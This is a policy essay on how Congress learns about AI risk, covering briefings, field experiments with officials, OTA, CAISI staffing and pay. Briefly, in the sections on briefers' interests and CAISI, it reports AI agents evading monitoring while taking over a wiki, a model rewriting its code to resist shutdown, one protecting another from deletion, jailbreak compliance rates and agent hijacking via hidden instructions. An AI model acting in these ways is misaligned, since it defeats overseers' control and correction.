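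House members had heard some of that disagreement two weeks before the April panel, at an April 16 roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives, academics and people introducing AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes the discussion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security.

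Members could raise any concern at the roundtable. They asked about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, military AI that might refuse an order to kill, and the use of AI in the war with Iran. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. With so many subjects in one session, they probably covered none in depth. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, a doubt about the institution more than about its members' knowledge.

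### Campaigners' repeated briefings

ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers they have never met, explain the risk of extinction in person, and ask for a public commitment. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months. The "100+" briefings that ControlAI advertises include both members and staff, so most were with staff.

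The group's best results come from Britain. In 16 months, 125 members of the national and devolved parliaments signed its statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of the politicians who met with the group and had not already supported the campaign, roughly half signed. That rate is impressive, but politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. A signature also shows agreement with the presenter, which doesn't require much understanding. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI. They disclose this connection, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

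Volunteers now use similar methods in Washington. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) offers a four-page leaflet to leave with an office and a one-page card for the volunteer, with a plan for a 30-minute meeting. The card is meant to contain lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", which appear to be the meetings a ControlAI adviser describes in a post about briefing more than 140 lawmakers. An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), shows that her first 70 briefings were with British parliamentarians, usually with two presenters. The advice may be sound, but most of the experience behind it is probably not from Congress.

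### The briefers' interests

An obvious objection is that AI companies are briefing the people who may regulate them, which could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned information management. A company can do all three in a briefing. The study collected experts' opinions but did not measure whether any official changed a decision.

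More recent figures from Britain show how unequal access can be. In official disclosures covering late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered the others by almost nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI is not entirely fair, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI was mainly approaching ordinary members of parliament. A similar count for Congress would be difficult because American lobbying disclosures do not list individual meetings.

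Companies also have something to gain from the details of a bill. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules built around requirements it says it already meets. Semafor reported that in the same month AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on an unpublished draft Senate bill. A staffer who had learned about AI mainly from those companies would have trouble noticing what the draft left out.

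Universities have interests as well. The speakers in the Stanford course's class on business were a venture capitalist, the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a senior director at Google DeepMind. One of Wednesday evening's speakers chairs the board of Google's parent company. According to the welcome note, American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. That is a reasonable argument, but it is also a request for money from the staffers, who help write the budget.

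A government agency with access to a model can do some of the teaching, and outsiders may know things that a company does not. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months without any monitoring system catching them, and two outside researchers discovered it by searching the internet. The usual objection to excluding companies is that officials would know less, because companies have the models and know them best. This is partly right, since nobody else could have decided to show Mythos to the committee in May.

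Campaigners, by contrast, are accused of picking the most frightening examples. *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), the leaflet that volunteers leave behind, includes a robot whose AI rewrote its own code to stop a person from switching it off, and a model that altered a file to protect another model from deletion. The figures on the volunteers' card, *Cheat Sheet* (2026), include a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", attributed to Anthropic's chief executive. A busy staffer could easily mistake that one man's guess for a measurement.

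Some of the industry's allies dismiss the warnings as politics. In September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism", according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that donate to liberal causes and warn that AI could destroy civilisation. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

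Campaigners can answer that someone deciding about safety needs to hear about failures more than successes, and that the Hugging Face attack happened outside any laboratory. This seems a good defence of choosing alarming cases, but a weaker one of leaving out the experimental conditions that produced them, which an official would need to judge how likely a repeat is.

### Attendance, turnover and obsolescence

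Members of Congress do not have to attend briefings, and several of the most relevant members missed the Mythos demonstration in May. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, they included Ogles, the committee's top Democrat Bennie Thompson, and Delia Ramirez, the top Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Ogles and Ramirez had other commitments, and Ramirez's staff were to tell her about it afterwards. If party control of the House changed, Thompson would by custom replace Garbarino, who arranged the sessions, as committee chair.

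Staff turnover is also a problem, but a limited one. The biographies in the Stanford programme show people moving between offices more than leaving Congress. One staffer had worked in Congress for 11 years, and another worked eight years for a Silicon Valley congresswoman before joining a congressman who represents part of the same area. Staffers who change offices keep their training, and some pass it on, like the Senate Republican policy staffer who writes a weekly update for colleagues. Even so, one course for 24 people cannot reach most of Congress's 535 voting members and their offices.

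Briefings are harder to keep up to date. The model that members watched in May already had a successor, Mythos 5, by the time Commerce restricted it on June 12. General lessons last longer than a demonstration of one model. A staffer who learns why companies test models before release, and how a test can miss something, can apply that to the next model. Repeated briefings also help, which supports ControlAI's method and the regular briefings that Anthropic says it gives to congressional staff. But whoever has the resources to brief officials most often will have the most influence over what they believe.

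### The Senate forums of 2023

Congress has tried a large programme of briefings before. During the 2023–2024 Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised three briefings for all senators and nine closed "AI Insight Forums". The first forum lasted three hours and included Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Some senators attacked the prominence of technology companies at these events. The Next Web fairly contrasts them with Sanders's briefing, to which he invited researchers instead of executives. The earlier forums were also closed, though the article suggests that privacy was new in 2026.

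The forums seem to have taught people something, or at least drawn those who wanted to learn. Capps, a participant, told Fortune (2023) that the senators asked strong, well-informed questions and went straight to whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. He saw around 80 staffers taking notes, and senators who were not taking part came in to listen.

In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a road map for AI policy. No statute on frontier models followed, and Raw Story notes that many of the advances senators learned about are now obsolete. The lack of a statute counts against the strong claim that officials will act once they understand. A well-informed senator still needs committee approval for a bill, floor time, and agreement on what the bill should do.

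The forums may still have improved later bills, or stopped bad ones, in ways that no one recorded. Interest rose suddenly in September 2026, when Cruz called AI "scary stuff" and dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals. That was after three years of briefings, but also after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. Separating the effect of a briefing from the effect of the news would require comparing officials who received one with similar officials who did not, and a few researchers have run trials of this kind.

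## What studies of officials show about briefings

Most trials of briefings for officials have nothing to do with AI. Researchers have emailed state legislators, briefed them in person and taught mayors about tax letters, then compared them with similar officials who received nothing. Different trials measured whether officials paid attention to a message, changed a belief, took a public position such as cosponsoring a bill, or changed a law, a budget or the way an agency works. A briefing can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. Only changes to laws, budgets or agency practice affect how the government handles AI risk, and researchers have measured these changes least.

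### Attention

The main experiment on AI policy is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story about AI, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff measured attention by counting clicks on links, registrations for a webinar for legislators, and attendance at it.

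Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more than the comparison group, and offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition.

Both percentages are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 5 percent of the comparison group had clicked, a 34 percent increase would mean fewer than two extra offices in every hundred. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) concludes that stories seem to help legislators get up to speed quickly. That conclusion goes beyond what the study measured, because a click shows interest but not learning.

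Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, which is encouraging. But so did offices in legislatures with more staff and money, which presumably need the help least. The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when messages about AI were still unusual for legislators.

Politicians' attention is scarce even for subjects that should interest them. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports another field experiment, in which most state legislators did not care to learn what their own constituents thought. Staff have little time too. In *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former Senate staffer recalls arriving as a fisheries biologist, inheriting everything from clean energy to contaminated industrial sites, and having to learn to put speed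 first.

### Beliefs

Officials seem to change their minds when they see research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Many then saw the result of a real evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and could revise their estimates. On average, they moved about 30 percent of the way towards the evaluation's result, though about a quarter made no change. They gave more weight to larger studies, though probably less than they should have.

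The officials were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see a result, so at least some of the demand for information was real. But the exercise took minutes, so it cannot show whether the new beliefs lasted.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports similar results. It compares legislators with a large sample of the public on what they know about the fiscal effects of proposals. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate after they read expert research. Their positions on the proposals also followed the facts more closely. In all this they largely resembled the public, which suggests that politicians are neither unusually well informed nor unusually stubborn.

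For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on policymakers, researchers, and people who carry out development programmes. The policymakers knew the least about the programmes but expected the best results and were the most certain of them. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news from evaluations than after bad news. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

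Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias towards good news and did not find it, although their estimates were imprecise. The neglect of uncertainty may matter more for AI. Suppose a company reports that its model broke into a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The true success rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 60 percent. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 27 to 33 percent. An official who ignores uncertainty would treat the two reports alike, and a briefing that gave only the 30 percent rate would make this mistake more likely.

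The researchers in each of these studies had a measured result to teach. Nobody has measured the chance that a developer will lose control of a future model, so a trial of AI briefings could not score officials on their estimates of it. The trial could check whether officials had learned to read a test report.

### Public positions

The experiment most like a Washington briefing took place in a state legislature. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, worked with the veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, in a state he does not name. A caucus staffer offered individual briefings to 76 members of the 99-member lower house, and all of them accepted. (The staffer briefed one by phone as she drove to the Capitol, and briefed another's assistant because the member could not attend.)

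The staffer briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 about veterans, so each legislator was in both the treatment group and the comparison group. The staffer explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, and left a short printed report. One bill, for example, would have stopped military training courses from using up students' eligibility for a public scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

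Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had been told about in this way and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6).

If the same effect held in the US House of Representatives, briefing all 435 members on one bill would raise the number of cosponsors from about 35 (8.1 percent) to about 59 (13.5 percent). The confidence interval for that gain of about 24 runs from 5 to 42. A majority of the House is 218 members. If a group briefed only 18 members, as ControlAI had, the expected gain would be about one cosponsor.

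Zelizer's result is also a two-thirds increase over the comparison rate, which sounds much more impressive than 24 people. But 24 cosponsors could matter to a bill that few members have heard of.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error. Among legislators who had not been briefed on it, 78 percent cosponsored it and 93 percent voted for it. Among those who had, cosponsorship was 16 points lower and support in the vote was 17 points lower. The numbers are small and the evidence on cosponsorship is weak, but the results suggest that the briefings did more than promote bills, which makes them easier to distinguish from lobbying.

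Veterans' bills were an easy case because no registered lobbyist represented veterans in that state, hardly anyone opposed helping them, and the legislators worked part-time with few staff. AI companies and campaigners both lobby Congress, and a member who supports an AI bill may make enemies. The effect could well be smaller in Congress, although members may have more to learn about AI than about scholarships.

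Who gives a briefing seems to matter. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' positions. They note that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. These findings suggest that companies and campaign groups are unlikely to win a member's support with one meeting, and that a committee may have more influence if it can send its own staff.

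Zelizer (2019) argues in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* that changing one legislator's mind can also lead colleagues to follow. If so, counting only the people who attend a briefing understates its effect, and a few influential members can spread a mistake.

### Law, money and practice

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment tracked what officials did after a briefing. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor explained how the letters worked and how much they had increased tax payments in earlier trials. Only 37.9 percent of those invited came, since they could network or attend other sessions instead.

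Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers telephoned mayors and tax officials. In the comparison group, about 32 percent of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21. Being invited raised adoption by only about four points, because most mayors did not attend.

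The session probably taught people something, since beliefs about the letters were about 20 percent closer to the research finding, even among tax officials who had not attended. But mayors may have acted because the session reminded them that such letters existed, regardless of the evidence. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can often adopt a policy alone. A member of Congress who wants an AI law needs hundreds of colleagues to agree, and a dispute between committees can stop the bill.

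American cities often do not act on evidence, even when they helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a low-cost letter or online message, such as a simplified request to pay an overdue traffic fine. The cities had helped design the trials and received the results, yet they adopted the tested message in only 27 percent of cases.

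The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30 percent of the changes with a positive and statistically significant result and 25 percent of those that appeared to make things worse. They were somewhat more likely to adopt changes with large effects, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending a similar message. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials where they had (67 percent), but in only 6 of the 52 where the message was new (12 percent). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mostly to inertia. An office can easily change the wording of a letter it already sends, but someone has to take responsibility for sending a new one. Forgetting was not the main problem, since 14 of the 15 staff members who recalled the results did so correctly.

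The cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing letter, so something else may explain part of the gap, but the gap persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. Employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

For AI, this suggests that officials are more likely to use what they learn if they already have a procedure they can change. An office that tests software before buying it could add a test for AI agents fairly easily. A department with no such procedure would need staff, money and an instruction from above, which another briefing wouldn't provide.

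The comparison below groups the studies by outcome.

| Outcome | Study | Participants | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 US state legislative offices | Emails about AI policy | Engagement up 28% with expert information and 34% with stories, relative to the comparison group |
| Belief | Hjort and colleagues, first experiment | 764 Brazilian municipal officials | Results of research on early childhood programmes | Estimates moved about 30% of the way to the research result |
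| Belief | Vivalt and Coville | Policymakers, practitioners and researchers | Results of programme evaluations | Larger changes after good news; little attention to uncertainty |
| Belief and position | *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* | Legislators and the public | Expert research on fiscal effects | More accurate beliefs, more closely related to positions |
| Public position | Zelizer | 76 state legislators | Individual briefings on bills | Cosponsorship up 5.4 points, from 8.1% |
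| Public position | Camp and colleagues | Legislators in two states | Lobbying | No detectable effect |
| Practice | Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | A 45-minute session on tax reminders | Adoption up 10.3 points among those who attended, from 31.7% |
| Practice | DellaVigna and colleagues | 30 US cities | Results of their own 73 trials | Cities adopted 27% of the changes |

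None of these experiments measured a change in a budget. The closest that any came to legislation was Zelizer's vote on the flawed bill.

### Surveys and campaigners' own figures

State Affairs reports that in an informal poll after a session at a conference of state legislators, 87 percent of those attending said their state's laws were inadequate to deter AI threats to elections. The poll is weak evidence of what officials think, partly because those attending may have come because they were already worried. Nobody seems to have asked them before the session, so the figure also cannot show whether the session changed anyone's mind.

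Campaign groups usually report how many officials they have met. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists audiences of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates what AI can do. These audiences include staff of the Commerce Department's standards institute, a group of lawmakers from several state legislatures, and police in the Washington area. The list shows that CivAI can get meetings with relevant people, but not what those people did afterward.

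ControlAI counts the politicians who signed its statement after a meeting, but some of them might have signed without one. Zelizer's experiment shows how much such a count can overstate the effect of briefings. Legislators in the experiment cosponsored bills 41 times after a briefing. At the rate in the comparison group, they would have done so about 25 times anyway, so the briefings plausibly caused about 16 of the cosponsorships.

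Groups that count their own successes also choose whom to approach, what qualifies as support and when to stop counting. Even when made honestly, these choices can inflate the figures. A group could fix much of this by choosing at random which offices to approach first, and having someone outside the group record what all the offices do before it approaches the rest.

### A trial in Congress

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial of AI briefings in Congress. The demonstrations and courses of 2026 may have changed what members and staff believe, but nobody has compared those who attended with similar people who did not.

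If such a trial covered only one bill, researchers would need about 500 legislators with a briefing and 500 without, nearly twice the membership of Congress, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Zelizer's by the usual statistical standard. Zelizer solved this problem by using 16 bills, which gave him 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. A congressional trial could also use several bills, since committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026 alone.

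Members also talk to one another, so some of what a briefed member learned would reach the comparison group and make the briefing look less effective. Researchers could reduce this by assigning whole offices to one group or the other and by recording which members work closely together. They would also have to count everyone they invited, including those who stayed away, or they would mostly be comparing interested members with uninterested ones.

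To test whether briefings had narrowed the knowledge gap, someone could return six months later with two alarming reports on AI models, one well supported and one flimsy, and ask staff which they would take to their boss. Cosponsorship would be the easiest outcome to record, but it would not show whether staff had learned to tell the difference. The new Congress in January 2027 would be a convenient time to start, because companies and campaigners will want to brief the new members anyway.

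## The case for technical staff inside government

Even a well-briefed official depends on whoever briefed her. She can ask a company better questions, but if the company says its new model is safe, she has no way to check. Supporters of in-house expertise conclude that the government needs its own staff who can test a model, interpret the results, and stay long enough to notice when the next model behaves differently.

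Both supporters and critics of Trump argue for technical staff inside government. Mahmood (2026) makes the case in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, which is very critical of him, also wants Congress to provide the talent for independent oversight. Mahmood argues that even a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have warned of AI's electricity shortage years in advance. That is easier to say in hindsight, since the same office would probably have issued some wrong warnings too.

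### From access to a report

Staff can learn something by testing the public version of a model, but its safeguards may hide what the model can do. They learn more with access to a version with fewer safeguards, a record of the model's actions and the developer's own test results.

Next they decide which harm worries them and design a test for it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent one, a chemistry test called DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The government chose the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising substances, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions.

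Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process can make a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale also kept the questions private, since a model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the underlying ability.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

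Someone then has to explain what the scores mean. A score of 50 percent on 600 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the gap between the typical and the best models is probably real. But a score of 67 percent does not mean a novice with the model has a 67 percent chance of making a weapon. Scale is interested in "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. To measure that directly, researchers would have to compare novices who use the model with novices who have only textbooks and a search engine. A staff chemist could also judge whether the model's mistakes would ruin a dangerous synthesis or only slow it down.

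A cabinet secretary needs a short report on what the model can help someone do, how certain the testers are, and what the department could do about it.

AI agents are harder to test, as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, explains in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Older methods checked only the final result, but an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Testers have to examine every step, and Kapoor says there is still no standard process for doing so.

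Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides how much of this the testers can do. CAISI's agreements do not require a developer to submit a model it keeps for its own use, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. They also give CAISI no right to inspect training records or internal reports of near misses. Some include confidentiality terms, which make companies more willing to share information but may limit what staff can tell other agencies.

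Companies also hire outside testers, whose access they can restrict or end. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that these testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He seems right about clearances for some of the worst risks, since a tester may need classified knowledge of weapons to tell whether a model's advice would work.

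### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by statute in 1972 and which began work in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. By the time it closed, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and had produced roughly 750 reports and other studies, usually with help from panels of outside experts. It normally set out options and their likely effects without recommending one.

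Some of OTA's best-known work examined whether a technology did what its supporters claimed. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them for this. In a 1988 report on President Reagan's planned missile defence, OTA warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time the country needed it.

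Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut government, and they began with Congress's own spending. OTA cost around $20 million a year. Its critics said its reports often came too late to affect a bill and that other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also thought its studies of missile defence were biased. Its defenders replied that good advice on one large programme could save far more than the office cost. Congress stopped funding OTA, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, so it could revive the office just by funding it.

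Two other congressional bodies have taken over part of the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service explains policy and law, and answers members' questions in confidence. A staffer can ask either for help with an AI bill, but neither is responsible for testing frontier models before release.

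The complaint about speed would be more serious for AI than it was for missile defence, because a slow report would go out of date just as briefings do. But OTA asked whether lie detector tests measure what people think they measure, and that question is just as relevant to AI.

### What CAISI does

CAISI, in the executive branch, is the closest thing to such a staff today. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write security guidelines, reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of national security risks. He also asked it to compare American and foreign models, look for hidden backdoors, coordinate testing with other agencies and represent the United States abroad. The White House then gave it a role in 15 more tasks in its AI Action Plan, including assessing whether AI could help with chemical and biological weapons and organising a hackathon.

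As of March 2026, CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to Mahmood. Many had worked at frontier AI companies or research universities. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment (making models behave as intended) at OpenAI. Mahmood puts CAISI's funding at $30 million since 2024, which is consistent with the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reports. He recommends $50 million to $100 million a year.

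CAISI has no statute of its own. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would give it one and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI's published evaluations show what a small team can do. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It later evaluated DeepSeek V4, and it has also studied how attackers can take over AI agents by hiding instructions in emails or web pages.

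In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented Trump's order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites people familiar with the matter, adds that CAISI continued to test models internally. In November, CAISI was still not publishing its own research (Scale published DualChem). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, announced a separate platform in July that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas.

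A detailed report on what a model can break may help attackers. This is a stronger reason to withhold those details than to withhold everything. If the government keeps every assessment secret, nobody outside it can find the mistakes.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left within three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of the parent institute, took over temporarily, according to Portfolio's *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026). At about the same time, the government announced "Gold Eagle", its clearinghouse for software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

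In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

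CAISI certainly got too little attention in June, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Fall was briefed on what it could do. The evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. The government had expert staff, access to the model and test results, but nobody had to consider the results.

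### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, created in 2024, advises on policy and enforces part of the EU's AI Act.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 20 to 30 (March 2026) | About $10 million a year | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISI's | More than $330 million committed in total | Voluntary |
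| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025), many of them not testers | Part of the Commission's budget, with no comparable total | Compulsory for general-purpose models on the EU market |

The British institute has 11 times as much funding as CAISI by Mahmood's totals, about eight times as much by the Associated Press's comparison of annual budgets, and almost six times as much according to Transformer. Even the lowest estimate is a large gap, given that the United States is home to most of the leading developers.

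The British institute also seems to have more influence than CAISI. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's work, because some of its findings may be confidential. Transformer also reports that the institute has closer ties to the rest of government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

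Access is voluntary in Britain too, so legal powers cannot explain the difference. Money, staff and connections probably explain more of it. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine a provider that refuses. Those enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether regulators with compulsory access find more problems than a well-funded institute that relies on voluntary access.

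### Pay, shares and departures

Under the 2025 federal pay scales, most civil servants could earn at most $195,200 a year, and a small number of senior officials, most of whom need Senate confirmation, could earn up to $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, according to the figures Mahmood uses. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But salary and bonuses together cannot normally exceed $250,600, so someone earning $195,200 can receive at most $55,400 more. OPM can make exceptions for posts it considers critical.

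Shares can be a bigger obstacle to hiring AI researchers than salary. Conflict-of-interest rules generally keep officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher may have to sell most of her shares in technology companies before she can do the job. Much of her wealth may be in one private company whose shares are hard to sell. But a tester with shares in OpenAI could profit from a favourable report on its next model, so relaxing the rules to make hiring easier would also make test results less trustworthy.

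Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post, and a security clearance can add months. The Office of Personnel Management has allowed agencies to skip many of the usual steps for technical AI jobs through 2028. Mahmood thinks this helps agencies choose among candidates more than it helps them attract candidates.

Agencies can also lose the experts they have. CISA, which must help design the test for covered frontier models, has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people. The Brennan Center says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 more positions, though some may already be vacant. MeriTalk puts the proposed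 budget cut at $385 million, while the Brennan Center put it at $700 million in June.

At his confirmation hearing on November 19, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, would not say whether he would seek a larger budget. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he told senators, and he promised to look for gaps first. That is reasonable, but an agency that has just lost many experienced people may find it harder to identify its gaps. A week earlier, Senate appropriators had proposed additional funding and protection for CISA's staffing.

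Higher pay would not have prevented all of this. Burns accepted a government job, but the White House removed him. Some officials attributed his removal to the White House's feud with Anthropic. An expert considering a similar job would have reason to worry about being removed, as well as about the salary.

### Short-term experts

The largest attempt to bring in technical people is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It is designed to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years, with managers from private companies. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or about 35 for every place. This shows public service still appeals to technologists, though expressing interest takes little effort and most of these people may know nothing about frontier models.

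Agencies pay the fellows' full salaries. Mahmood proposes that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of that cost. This would be $50,000 for each of 1,000 fellows, which implies a salary of about $150,000. The June order also told OPM to use Tech Force to hire more people in cybersecurity. A thousand technologists could greatly improve payment systems and websites without ever testing a frontier model. Those who do learn to test one will leave within two years unless an agency can keep them.

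NSPM-11 ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve for emergencies, which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside AI experts the government could call on. Mahmood proposes a similar reserve for Tech Force, in which members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Reservists could bring current knowledge that permanent staff lack. But an engineer who examines a competitor's unreleased model in March and returns to her own company in April has a conflict of interest that selling her shares would not fix.

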